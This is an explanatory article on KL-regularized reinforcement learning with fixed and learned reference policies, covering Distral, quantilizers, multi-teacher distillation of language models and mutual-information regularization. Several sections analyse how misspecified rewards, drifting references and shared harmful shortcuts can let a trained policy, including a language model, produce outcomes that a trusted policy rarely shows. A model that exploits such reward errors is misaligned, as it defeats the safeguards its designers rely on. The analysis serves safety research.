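# Learned reference policies in KL-regularized multitask reinforcement learning

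## Penalizing departure from a reference policy

KL-regularized reinforcement learning methods train an agent to earn reward while keeping its behaviour close to a reference policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a screen), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A task is one such problem with its own reward function, such as reaching a particular door. In multitask learning an agent faces many tasks, and designers hope that progress on one will help with the others.

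KL-regularized methods add a second policy, the reference policy π0, and subtract a penalty from the reward when π departs from it. In the simplest versions, π0 stays fixed during training, while in others it is trained as well.

The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π0(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions a. This is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, taken over the actions that π itself chooses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If π0 splits its choices evenly between two actions and π takes the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the policies agree, and infinite when π sometimes takes an action that π0 never takes.

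### The objective and its solution

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, start from an objective that combines the two quantities:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − c · KL(π‖π0) ) ],

with the expectation over runs in which the agent follows π, and the divergence taken in the state reached at step t. The penalty weight c is the reward that the agent forgoes per nat.

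For a single decision the best policy has an exact formula. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − c · ( ln(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Everything except r(a) and the log-ratio is the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) therefore leaves

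π(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/c) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Call this solution π†. Substituting it back shows that any policy π scores exactly c·ln Z − c·KL(π‖π†), so π† is the only maximum.

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose π0 takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With c = 10 the agent takes B about 11% of the time, with c = 1 about 23%, and with c = 0.1 almost always. A large penalty weight keeps the agent near π0. A small one makes it strongly favor the actions with the highest reward, but it still never takes an action to which π0 gives probability zero, however large the finite reward.

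In a problem with many steps, the soft value Q(s,a) replaces r(a). Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is V(s) = c·ln Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/c). The optimal policy is π0(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/c). *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for c = 1.

If π0 is uniform, with equal probability on each of n actions, the divergence equals ln n minus the entropy of π, a measure of how evenly π spreads its choices. Up to a constant, the agent then receives a bonus of c per nat of entropy. Galashov and colleagues write that such a bonus is usually used because it improves exploration, by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single action too early, and because it makes the policy more robust to disturbances. They also find a uniform π0 hard to justify when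 the action space is large.

### What a fixed, trusted reference guarantees

A reference policy can also guard against a badly specified reward. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy "trusted" if it avoids the particular bad outcomes that the designers want to prevent, though it may be unreliable in other respects. If such an outcome is impossible under the trusted policy, it is also impossible under every policy at finite KL divergence from it.

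Other measures of distance can lack this property. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation distance (the largest gap between two policies' probabilities for any one event), only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely than they were under the reference. If the reward is wrong, those may be the actions the policy should avoid, even when the reference is trustworthy.

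For outcomes that are rare under π0 without being impossible, the guarantee is a number. Take any event that may occur during a run, say a robot leaving its marked area, and let its probability be q under π0 and p under π. If π may spend at most B nats over the whole run, then

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ B.

The left side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables. The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, a lemma in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016), which states that transforming data cannot make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. Recording only whether one event occurred in a full run transforms the data, so the divergence between the distributions of that yes-or-no answer cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions of full runs. An appendix to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality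 in the other direction, to find the least divergence needed to raise a language model's success rate on a problem.

Suppose q is one in a million and B is 2. At p = 0.18, the first term is 0.18·ln 180,000, about 2.18, and the second is 0.82·ln 0.82, about −0.16. The total is just over 2, so the ceiling is slightly lower, at 0.179. An event that the trusted policy produces once in a million runs can therefore occur in more than one run in six.

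Making an event rarer under the reference policy does surprisingly little to limit it. With q at one in a trillion, 2 nats still allow a probability of about 0.083, because the divergence needed to reach a given probability grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the two-outcome divergence to calculate the budget that could overturn an AI adviser's default option. This budget rises ever faster as the default nears certainty, but it is small for weaker preferences. About 0.5 nats brings a 90% preference down to even odds, and about 6.2 nats does the same to a preference of 999,999 in a million.

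The budget in the inequality covers the whole run. Since the environment responds in the same way to both policies, the divergence between their runs is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so 0.01 nats a step comes to 2 nats over 200 steps. Discounting can further obscure this accumulation, because the objective gives late departures less weight while the event bound gives them full weight.

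Many methods also fix the penalty weight c and leave B open, so the size of the reward determines how far the agent moves. If all outcomes other than the one-in-a-million event have the same reward, the optimal policy produces the event with probability 0.179 when its reward is about 12.3c higher than theirs. The agent then gains about 2.2c in expected reward and incurs a penalty of 2c. A reward function that overrates the event by one or two times c does almost no harm, but one that overrates it by 15c makes the event happen most of the time. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) similarly warns that KL regularization alone can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare.

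The penalty also does not distinguish good departures from bad ones, so any information about what to avoid has to come from π0. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes training against automatic checkers that make mistakes, a fixed reference limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward.

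### The quantilizer's stricter bound

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, limits departures in another way. It ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction f (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is because the quantilizer discards everything below a threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities by at most 1/f. If no action has a negative cost, the same limit applies to expected cost, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution.

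One can put this limit and the KL limit in the same unit. When the ranking divides cleanly at f, the quantilizer lies exactly ln(1/f) nats from its base. Two nats then correspond to f = 0.135 and a maximum scaling of 7.4. For an event with probability one in a million under the reference, the highest possible probabilities are:

| Divergence from the reference (nats) | Any policy within that KL budget | Quantilizer at that divergence |
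|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0000011 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.0000016 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.0000074 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.022 |

The gap arises because KL divergence limits the average log-ratio, so a few ratios can still be enormous. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio directly. A KL-penalized agent's largest ratio is also limited if its rewards are bounded. In a single decision where the best and worst rewards differ by R, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/c). That factor is again 7.4 when R = 2c, but it is over three million when R = 15c.

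The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on its base distribution, and in practice designers may have only samples from it. Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games, with deliberately misspecified rewards. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximized the given reward. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in only one game, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward.

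### Where the reference policy comes from

Designers can choose π0 in advance, fit it to a trusted demonstrator, or fit it to the agent's own policies. The same event bound holds in each case, but how useful it is in practice depends on the choice.

The uniform policy is a reference chosen in advance, but it isn't designed to avoid accidents. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) uses as its reference a behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states. The trained policy is that behaviour policy reweighted by exponentiated Q-values, much as in the formula for π†. To keep the divergence finite, the method smooths the reference so that every action has some positive probability. This weakens the safety guarantee, because the penalty then doesn't completely rule out any action. Safety during data collection depends on gathering the data with the unsmoothed policy.

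People can often demonstrate a trusted policy that nobody can write down. Designers then train a model to predict the demonstrator's actions and use it as π0. In the event bound, q is then the model's probability of the event, which may differ from the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized model, a Bayesian imitator that weighs many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves.

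A reference fitted to the agent's own policies needs no demonstrator. As the agent acts, supervised learning adjusts π0 to predict its actions, and the agent trains with a penalty for departing from the adjusted π0. Galashov and colleagues train a "default policy" this way alongside the agent. In *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), agents working on different tasks share one such reference.

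Learned reference policies were meant to speed up learning and improve transfer between tasks; safety was not among the stated aims. A uniform reference carries no information about useful behaviour, so a humanoid robot with many joints could move at random for a very long time before it happened to walk. Yet walking is much the same whichever goal the robot is heading for, and an agent in a maze mostly moves forward whatever its task. Galashov and colleagues wanted π0 to absorb such habits so that the agent would have to learn only the exceptions, and they report substantial speed-ups on some tasks. Teh and colleagues also wanted to address a problem that arises when one network learns several tasks, which is that the updates for different tasks can interfere, or one task can dominate the rest. Tirumala and colleagues consider a reference good if it is general enough to cover the solutions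 to many tasks and narrow enough to make exploration manageable.

A reference that does all this may still be a poor safeguard. When π0 is a fixed policy that somebody had reason to trust, q describes that policy. Once π0 learns from the agent, q depends partly on what the agent has been doing. If a bad outcome earns high reward during training, the agent may produce it more often, the reference may come to assign it a higher probability, and the next departure in that direction may incur a smaller penalty. The event bound holds at every stage, but relative to a reference that has changed. It is therefore an open question how far the penalty still limits behaviour that a trusted policy would rarely show.

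## Distral: one policy distilled from many tasks

Distral, short for "distill and transfer learning", trains one reference policy on the behaviour of several task policies and penalizes each task policy for departing from it. Teh and colleagues attribute interference between tasks that share a network to the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that task's return fastest. When the gradients point in different directions, each task's updates act as noise for the others, and a task with rewards in the hundreds can dominate one with rewards of single points.

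Distral shares behaviour instead of parameters. Every task has its own policy, and the only necessary link between tasks is the KL penalty. Teh and colleagues argue that the parameters of a deep network mean little by themselves, so it makes more sense to keep the policies' action probabilities close than their parameters.

### A joint objective for all the policies

The objective covers the reference policy π0 and the task policies π1 to πn together:

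J(π0, π1, …, πn) = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − c · ln(πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ)) − h · ln πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ],

with the expectation for task i over runs in which the agent follows πᵢ. Averaged over the actions that πᵢ takes, the second term is c times the KL divergence from π0. The third is an entropy bonus with a weight of its own, h. The tasks share their states and actions but can differ in their rewards and in how the environment responds.

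Teh and colleagues first maximize J by alternating between two steps. The first step holds π0 still, which splits the objective into a separate problem for each task. Soft Q-learning solves each one by repeatedly updating the soft values until they agree with one another. Qᵢ keeps its earlier meaning, while the entropy bonus changes the value of a state to

Vᵢ(s) = (c + h) · ln Σ π0(a|s)^α · exp(Qᵢ(s,a)/(c + h)), where α = c/(c + h).

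The best task policy is then

πᵢ(a|s) = π0(a|s)^α · exp((Qᵢ(s,a) − Vᵢ(s))/(c + h)).

Without the entropy bonus, α is 1 and this is the familiar reweighting of the reference policy by exponentiated value. When α is 0, the reference policy has no effect and the tasks learn independently.

Values of α between 0 and 1 flatten the reference. Suppose two actions are equally valuable and π0 takes them 90% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, their odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the task policy takes them 75% and 25% of the time. The flattening is much stronger for rare actions. If π0 takes an action once in a million decisions, the task policy takes it about once in a thousand, even though the action earns nothing extra. The entropy bonus therefore weakens π0's restraint on the task policy, even before π0 has learned anything from the agent.

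The second step holds the task policies still and refits π0. The only part of J that contains π0 is

c · Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ln π0(aₜ|sₜ) ],

which is the log-likelihood of the task policies' actions under π0, with later actions discounted. Maximizing it is ordinary supervised learning: π0 learns to predict what the task policies do. This is the distillation in Distral's name. If π0 can take any form, the best fit in each state is an average of the task policies,

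π0(a|s) = Σᵢ dᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ dᵢ(s),

where dᵢ(s) is the discounted frequency with which task i visits state s. The same average appears in the theory of mutual information, the subject of the next section.

If one task policy visits a corridor square 30 times and always moves right, and another visits it 10 times and always moves left, the fitted π0 moves right there 75% of the time and left 25%. It gives standing still a probability of zero, so with α = 1 no task policy could ever stand still there. In their grid-world experiment, Teh and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary observation of each action in each state. With five possible actions, the probabilities become 69% for right, 24% for left and about 2% for each of the other three.

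The next round of soft Q-learning then uses the refitted π0. Actions that help in one task can therefore spread to the others, because the new π0 reduces the KL penalty for taking them.

### Two columns and the pull to the centroid

With deep networks, alternating between the two steps can be slow, so Teh and colleagues also train all the policies at once by gradient ascent. The simplest design gives every policy a separate network. Their "two-column" design instead copies the form of the optimal task policy. A shared network, the first column, computes a score g0(a|s) for every action, and π0 is proportional to exp(g0(a|s)). Each task adds a column that computes a correction gᵢ(a|s), so that

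πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp( α · g0(a|s) + gᵢ(a|s)/(c + h) ).

A task column only has to learn how its task differs from the common behaviour. All the task policies can immediately use what the shared column learns, which speeds up transfer but can also cut short a task's own exploration.

The gradient for the shared column has two parts. One is the usual policy gradient, which is there because the shared column helps to choose every action. The other comes from the penalty and equals

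c · Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Σₐ (πᵢ(a|sₜ) − π0(a|sₜ)) · ∇g0(a|sₜ) ].

It raises an action's score when the task policies take that action more often than π0 does, and lowers it when they take it less often. If three task policies move right with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 while π0 is at 0.5, the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4. Their sum is positive, so π0 shifts towards moving right. At 0.6, the mean of the three probabilities, the differences sum to zero and the pull on π0 stops. Teh and colleagues call this point the centroid of the task policies. It is the plain mean only if all tasks visit the state equally often; otherwise, tasks that visit it more often get more weight.

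In the separate-network design only the second part remains, so π0 only imitates. In the two-column design rewards also train π0 directly, which makes it a better policy on its own but a less neutral record of behaviour.

### How the penalty can vanish

Teh and colleagues examine a limiting case with one task and no entropy bonus. The reference that best fits the task policy is that policy itself. Once the two match, the KL penalty is zero and the objective contains only the return. Training then converges to a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value.

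The weight c stays the same throughout. In a single decision, each round multiplies π0 by exp(r/c), and refitting turns the result into the next π0. After k rounds,

πₖ(a) ∝ π_start(a) · exp(k · r(a)/c),

which is what a fixed reference would give with the penalty weight cut to c/k. Take the earlier example of actions A and B, in which B starts at 10% and a fixed reference with c = 10 holds it at about 11%. If π0 is refitted after every round, B reaches 50% after 22 rounds and 99% after 68.

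Refitting the reference can make rare events common in the same way. Suppose the starting policy produces a bad outcome once in a million decisions, and a faulty reward overrates it by exactly c. With a fixed reference, the outcome's probability rises to less than three in a million. With refitting, it passes one half in the fourteenth round. By then the policy is nearly 7 nats from where it started, although no single round moves it by more than about 0.12 nats. Teh and colleagues liken the process to trust-region methods, which keep each update within a small KL distance of the previous policy and also end in greedy policies. In both cases the KL term limits how fast the policy changes, but the reward determines where it ends up. A reference that is a moving average of the agent's own past policies raises a similar concern.

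The entropy bonus prevents the greedy ending. When π0 equals π1 the KL term is still zero, but the agent goes on earning h per nat of entropy. The policy settles at

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/h),

which keeps some probability on every action. In the example with A and B, h = 1 leaves B at 73%.

The starting reference policy does not appear in this formula. Each round raises the previous π0 to the power α, so after k rounds the starting policy has an exponent of α^k. At α = 0.5, that exponent is below 0.001 after ten rounds. The bonus therefore preserves exploration but not the starting policy's caution. If the starting policy avoided an action for a reason that the reward omits, the agent eventually takes that action as often as any other of equal value.

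With several tasks, the KL penalty stays above zero as long as the task policies disagree, because no single π0 can match them all. It doesn't protect against bad behavior that the policies share. If every task rewards the same bad shortcut, π0 shifts toward it along with the task policies, just as it would with a single task.

Without an entropy bonus, one easy task can also pull all the others towards its solution. Suppose the agent soon solves the easy task, while the other tasks give no reward until it finds something hard to reach. Until then, the policies for those tasks only minimize the KL penalty, which they do by copying π0. Meanwhile, π0 moves towards the easy task's policy. For example, suppose eight tasks visit a state equally often, the solved task's policy always moves right there, and π0 starts by moving right 50% of the time. The gap between π0's probability of moving right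 and 100% then shrinks by one eighth each round. After 10 rounds π0 moves right 87% of the time, and after 30 rounds 99%. By then all the policies follow the easy task's solution, and those for the unsolved tasks may explore too little to ever find their own rewards.

The exponent α counters this capture. When π0 is 99% certain of an action and α = 0.5, the policy for a task without rewards still selects another action about 9% of the time. Teh and colleagues gave entropy its own weight to maintain this exploration.

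### Experiments in grid worlds and 3D games

The first experiment used a grid world with two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task placed the goal on a different square. The agent could stand still or move in four directions, and it received a reward of −0.1 per step, −0.5 for hitting a wall, and +1 for reaching the goal. Distral used only the KL penalty and alternated between soft Q-learning and distillation. It learned better policies than soft Q-learning trained on each task separately, and learned them faster and more stably.

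The learned reference reflects what the tasks had in common. Goals lie in both rooms, so a reference conditioned only on the agent's position would average leftward and rightward trips through the corridor. Teh and colleagues also conditioned it on the previous action and reward. The resulting π0 in effect favors continuing in the same direction, which is useful whichever room holds the goal.

The larger experiments took place in first-person 3D environments, where the agent saw only a small colour image. The baseline was A3C, in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and send policy gradients to shared parameters. Teh and colleagues tested three forms of it: a separate policy for each task, one policy for all tasks, and a two-column network without the KL penalty. They also tested four versions of Distral, with one or two columns and with or without the entropy bonus. They ran each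 of the seven algorithms 36 times on each set of tasks, four times for every combination of three entropy settings and three learning rates.

| Task set | Tasks | What differs between tasks | Strongest Distral versions | Comparison with A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 8 | The maze, which stays fixed within a task | Two columns | Faster, with higher final scores than all three baselines |
| Navigation | 4 | The objective; maps change every episode | Two columns | Higher final scores and more stable runs |
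| Laser-tag | 8 | Maps, opponents and the skills needed | One column | Clearly better than one policy for all tasks; not significantly better than separate policies |

In the mazes, both versions of A3C with shared parameters learned well in some runs and failed in others, or learned and then got worse. Distral had a much larger share of good runs, and its two-column version with the entropy bonus was the most reliable. Teh and colleagues attributed the failures to interference between tasks but did not measure it directly. The learning curves average only the four runs at the best of nine settings, so the results from all 36 runs are better evidence of stability.

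Laser-tag is the harder test of whether a shared reference helps, because its levels have less in common; only some require jumping, for example. The best baseline on these levels was A3C trained separately on each task. Teh and colleagues conclude that Distral is much better when tasks share enough behaviour and only competitive otherwise. They also concede that interference can still affect the task policies, because π0 passes the differences between tasks back to them. A two-column agent needs at most twice the computation of A3C, but in practice it takes only slightly longer to run because much of the running time is spent simulating the games.

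The versions without an entropy bonus learned quickly in the mazes but finished with lower scores, and they also levelled off early in laser-tag. This fits the prediction that a KL penalty with a learned reference stops restraining greedy behaviour. However, the comparison is not a clean test because the experimenters fixed the sum c + h and set α to either 1 or 0.5, so adding the bonus at a given sum also halved the KL weight. Their search over three values of the sum partly makes up for this.

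The Distral paper also reports how π0 performed by itself in the mazes. π0 scored higher when training used only the KL penalty, probably because the entropy bonus let the task policies stray further from π0. Designers who want a capable shared policy may therefore prefer a setting that makes the task policies explore less. All these comparisons concern returns and stability, so they give no direct evidence on whether π0 keeps dangerous behaviour rare.

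### Specialists distilled into one language model

Distillation from several task policies predates Distral. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained separate agents on Atari games and then taught one network to imitate them. The combined network outperformed both its single-game teachers and a network that had learned the games jointly by reinforcement learning. *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2016) likewise trained one network to imitate several expert players. In both methods the student learns from the experts but does not influence them. Fox, Moshkovitz and Tishby (2016) came closer to Distral's loop. They learned several shared policies, called options, and assigned tasks to them by clustering, but only in problems small enough to store in a table. In the two-room world they learned two options, whereas Distral learned one reference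 policy that takes more of the past into account.

Developers of language models now use the one-way version on a large scale. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Reinforcement learning can make it better at mathematics, programming or following instructions, but training on all of these at once makes the tasks interfere with each other again. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) instead describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which developers train a specialist for each domain and then distill all the specialists into one student.

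In *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the specialists and the student all start from the same fine-tuned model. The specialists train separately with reinforcement learning and then stay frozen. The student generates an answer to each prompt, and the specialist for the prompt's domain provides its token probabilities at every position. Training reduces KL(student‖specialist), averaged over those positions. Because the student trains on its own answers, it gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes create.

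Ma and colleagues tested MOPD on a model with 30 billion parameters and scored the results on a scale where the starting student is 0 and the specialists are 1. MOPD reached 0.937, against 0.882 for reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the domains. Replacing the mathematics specialist with a larger, more capable model of different origin cut the score to 0.600, and one variant of the training collapsed. At the start of training, this outside teacher was about 0.19 nats per token from the student, compared with 0.04 for a specialist of the same origin as the student.

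Distilling specialists into one student keeps Distral's distillation but drops its penalty on specialists for departing from π0. The student is the counterpart of π0, but the specialists have usually finished training before the student begins. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten specialists replaced the developer's earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists and deliberately omitting a reward term, because the goal was to match the specialists rather than surpass them. In *Motif 3* (2026), a student learns from seven specialists without a reward or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

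The half of Distral that MOPD keeps also works differently. Distral fits π0 by minimizing KL(πᵢ‖π0), and the best fit is an average of the policies πᵢ. MOPD reverses the divergence, putting the student first. Suppose one specialist produces some bad action 10% of the time and another produces it once in a million, and both supervise the same prompts with equal weight. Distral's fit produces the action 5% of the time. The reversed divergence gives about 0.03%, so one specialist that rarely produces an action can almost rule it out. MOPD generally loses this protection because each prompt goes to only one specialist. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists safety among the specialists' domains, but a safety specialist that supervises only safety prompts can influence programming answers only if what the student learns from it carries over to programming.

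Separating the specialists does not fully remove interference. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that in models of three sizes, feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the student's updates. The student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Rescaling each domain's feedback by its measured spread helped, mainly by weakening the instruction-following feedback.

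Some developers do add an anchor, but they attach it to the student. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked with six specialists that had moved far from their shared starting model. Plain MOPD recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain, while a fuller recipe recovered 97%. The fuller recipe began by averaging the parameters of the starting model and all the specialists, and kept a frozen copy of the result as an extra teacher. Liang and colleagues compare this teacher to a KL penalty because it holds the student near its starting point, though it has no effect on the specialists. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between a penalty that limits how far a policy moves and a teacher that gives it behaviour to copy.

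The distilled student can still influence later specialists by serving as their starting point. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from their first student and repeated the distillation, which raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986. Unlike a penalty, a starting point does not discourage the specialists from moving away from the student. If developers added such a penalty, the procedure would be a slow form of Distral's loop, and the reference could drift from one generation to the next, as it does in the single-task case.

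The nearest thing to Distral's feedback is a method in which the specialists teach one another while they are still learning. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, alternate between two phases. In the first, each specialist trains on its own domain's rewards. In the second it continues this training but also answers prompts from another specialist's domain, and receives the signal

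ln π_j(token) − ln π_k(token),

where π_k is the specialist writing the answer and π_j the one whose domain it is. Averaged over the tokens that π_k writes, the signal equals −KL(π_k‖π_j). It therefore works as a KL penalty whose reference is another policy in training. With three specialists, the one for text reasoning acts as a hub and exchanges lessons with those for images and video. Unlike π0, the hub has rewards of its own to pursue. At the end, the method averages the specialists' parameters into one model.

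After merging, text and image specialists trained this way on a small model averaged 57.7 across 12 benchmarks. Distillation between finished specialists gave 56.1 or 56.3, depending on which specialist was the teacher. With video added, the method scored 58.1 and MOPD scored 57.0. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to the specialists staying similar enough to learn from each other. In a separate test, they found that students gained more from a teacher whose most likely tokens overlapped more with their own.

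Distral applies its KL penalty to each policy on the same task where that policy earns reward. Here, the penalty applies only on other specialists' prompts. Each specialist is trained to maximize reward on its own prompts without a KL term, while the others learn to imitate it on those prompts. If a specialist learned a harmful shortcut that earned high reward in its domain, the penalty would not discourage the shortcut there, and training could pass it on to the other specialists.

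## Mutual-information regularization: the reference as average behaviour

When Distral refits its reference policy, the best fit in each state is an average of the task policies. The same holds for any reference policy that lacks some of the agent's information, and it gives the KL penalty a second meaning. Take a single decision. Let s be whatever the agent sees and the reference does not, either a state or a task, and let p(s) be how often each s occurs. The agent follows π(a|s), while π0(a) has to give the same probabilities whatever s is. Training both policies together means maximizing

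J(π, π0) = Σ p(s) · [ Σ π(a|s) · r(s,a) − c · KL(π(·|s)‖π0) ].

### Why the best reference is an average

The reward does not depend on π0, so the best reference for a given π is the one with the smallest average penalty. Let m(a) = Σ p(s)·π(a|s) be the marginal action distribution, which is how often the agent takes each action overall. Adding and subtracting ln m(a) inside the log-ratio splits the average divergence into two terms:

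Σ p(s) · KL(π(·|s)‖π0) = Σ p(s) · KL(π(·|s)‖m) + KL(m‖π0).

Only the last term contains π0. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π0 equals m, so the optimal reference is m, the agent's own average behaviour. The remaining term is the mutual information between s and the action, written I(S;A). It measures, in nats, how much an observer learns about the action from s.

Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the agent chooses action A over action B 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second. Its average policy chooses each action half the time. Each task policy has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from that average, so the mutual information between task and action is also 0.37 nats. If the reference instead copied the first task's policy, the divergence would be zero in the first task and 1.76 nats in the second, or 0.88 on average. The extra 0.51 nats is the KL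 divergence of the average policy from that reference.

Once π0 is optimal, J equals the expected reward minus c·I(S;A). The penalty now applies to behaving differently in different states. An agent that behaves the same way in every state incurs no penalty, no matter how harmful that behaviour is or how unlikely it was under the initial policy.

If the reference depends on the state but not the task, the averaging is separate for each state and the penalty becomes a conditional mutual information. The next section covers this case.

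### The Blahut-Arimoto alternation

The best π for a given reference is the familiar reweighting, and the best reference for a given π is the marginal. No closed formula gives both at once, but alternating between them finds the answer:

1. Start with a reference π0 that gives every action some probability.
2. For each s, set π(a|s) = π0(a)·exp(r(s,a)/c)/Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one.
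3. Replace π0(a) with Σ p(s)·π(a|s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policies stop changing.

J cannot decrease in either step. Gottwald and Braun (2018) note in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* that the problem is convex for a single decision, so the alternation cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

The procedure comes from rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of lossy compression. When a channel has too little capacity to transmit messages exactly, the theory gives the lowest rate of information that keeps the average error below a chosen level. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published an algorithm of this type in 1972. To apply the procedure to decisions, one treats the agent as a channel from state to action and replaces negative error with reward.

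Ortega and Braun (2013) arrived at the same penalty by modelling bounded rationality, or how agents with limited computing resources make decisions. Their agent adapts a prior policy to each situation, and the KL divergence measures the computational effort this takes. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, illustrate this effort with an agent that draws candidate actions from the prior until one passes a test based on its utility. The average number of draws is at least the exponential of the divergence, so a divergence of 2 nats requires an average of at least 7.4 draws. They then ask which prior minimizes the average effort. The answer is again the marginal, and the average divergence from it is the mutual information. Tishby and Polani (2011) had already applied the idea to sequences of decisions.

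### Two tasks and three actions

In a small example, two tasks are equally likely. Action A gives a reward of 1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, B does the reverse, and C gives 0.6 in both. The table compares a fixed reference that assigns each action probability one third with the optimal learned reference.

| Penalty weight | Reference | Action probabilities in task 1 | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
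| c = 0.5 | Fixed, uniform | A 63%, B 9%, C 28% | 0.68 |
| c = 0.5 | Learned: half A, half B | A 88%, B 12%, C 0% | 0.72 |
| c = 2 | Fixed, uniform | A 41%, B 25%, C 34% | 0.57 |
| c = 2 | Learned: only C | C 100% | 0.60 |

With the smaller penalty weight, c = 0.5, the agent does better by behaving differently in each task. Its average reward is 0.88, and subtracting the information penalty of 0.5 × 0.33 leaves 0.72. At c = 2, the same kind of specialization would score only 0.56 after the penalty, so the agent always takes the compromise action, which incurs no penalty.

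The optimal reference changes abruptly between the two regimes at c = 1.22. Above this value it contains only C, while just below it contains only A and B, and the policy for task 1 already chooses A 69% of the time. Genewein and colleagues found similar jumps in a simulated shop that recommends a second item to each customer. The reward is 3 for the ideal match, 2.2 for the best-seller of the right category, and 1.6 for the best-seller of a broader category. As the penalty weight falls, the set of recommendations in use stays the same for a while and then changes suddenly, usually from broad recommendations to more specific ones.

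To see why C disappears at c = 0.5, combine steps 2 and 3. Each round multiplies π0(a) by a growth factor,

g(a) = Σ p(s) · exp(r(s,a)/c)/Z(s).

At the optimum, g equals 1 for every action with positive probability and is at most 1 for the others. When the reference is half A and half B, Z is 4.19 in both tasks and exp(0.6/0.5) is 3.32, so g(C) is 3.32/4.19 = 0.79. Any small share of C would therefore shrink by about a fifth each round. Starting from one third, C falls to 4.6% after ten rounds and 0.5% after twenty, and it approaches its optimal probability of zero only in the limit.

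If the reference gives action C a probability of exactly zero, no task policy can take it. Refitting the reference multiplies the old probability, so alternating between policy updates and refitting cannot restore C, even if a third task were added in which only C gave reward. A fixed uniform reference leaves every action available, so a learned reference can be much more restrictive.

### Consideration sets

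The same zeros appear in the economic theory of rational inattention, which models people for whom getting information about their options takes effort or time. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay find that such a person's best strategy is a generalized logit rule, in which choice probabilities depend on both the true payoffs and the person's prior beliefs. The rule has the form of step 2, with the person's average choices in place of π0.

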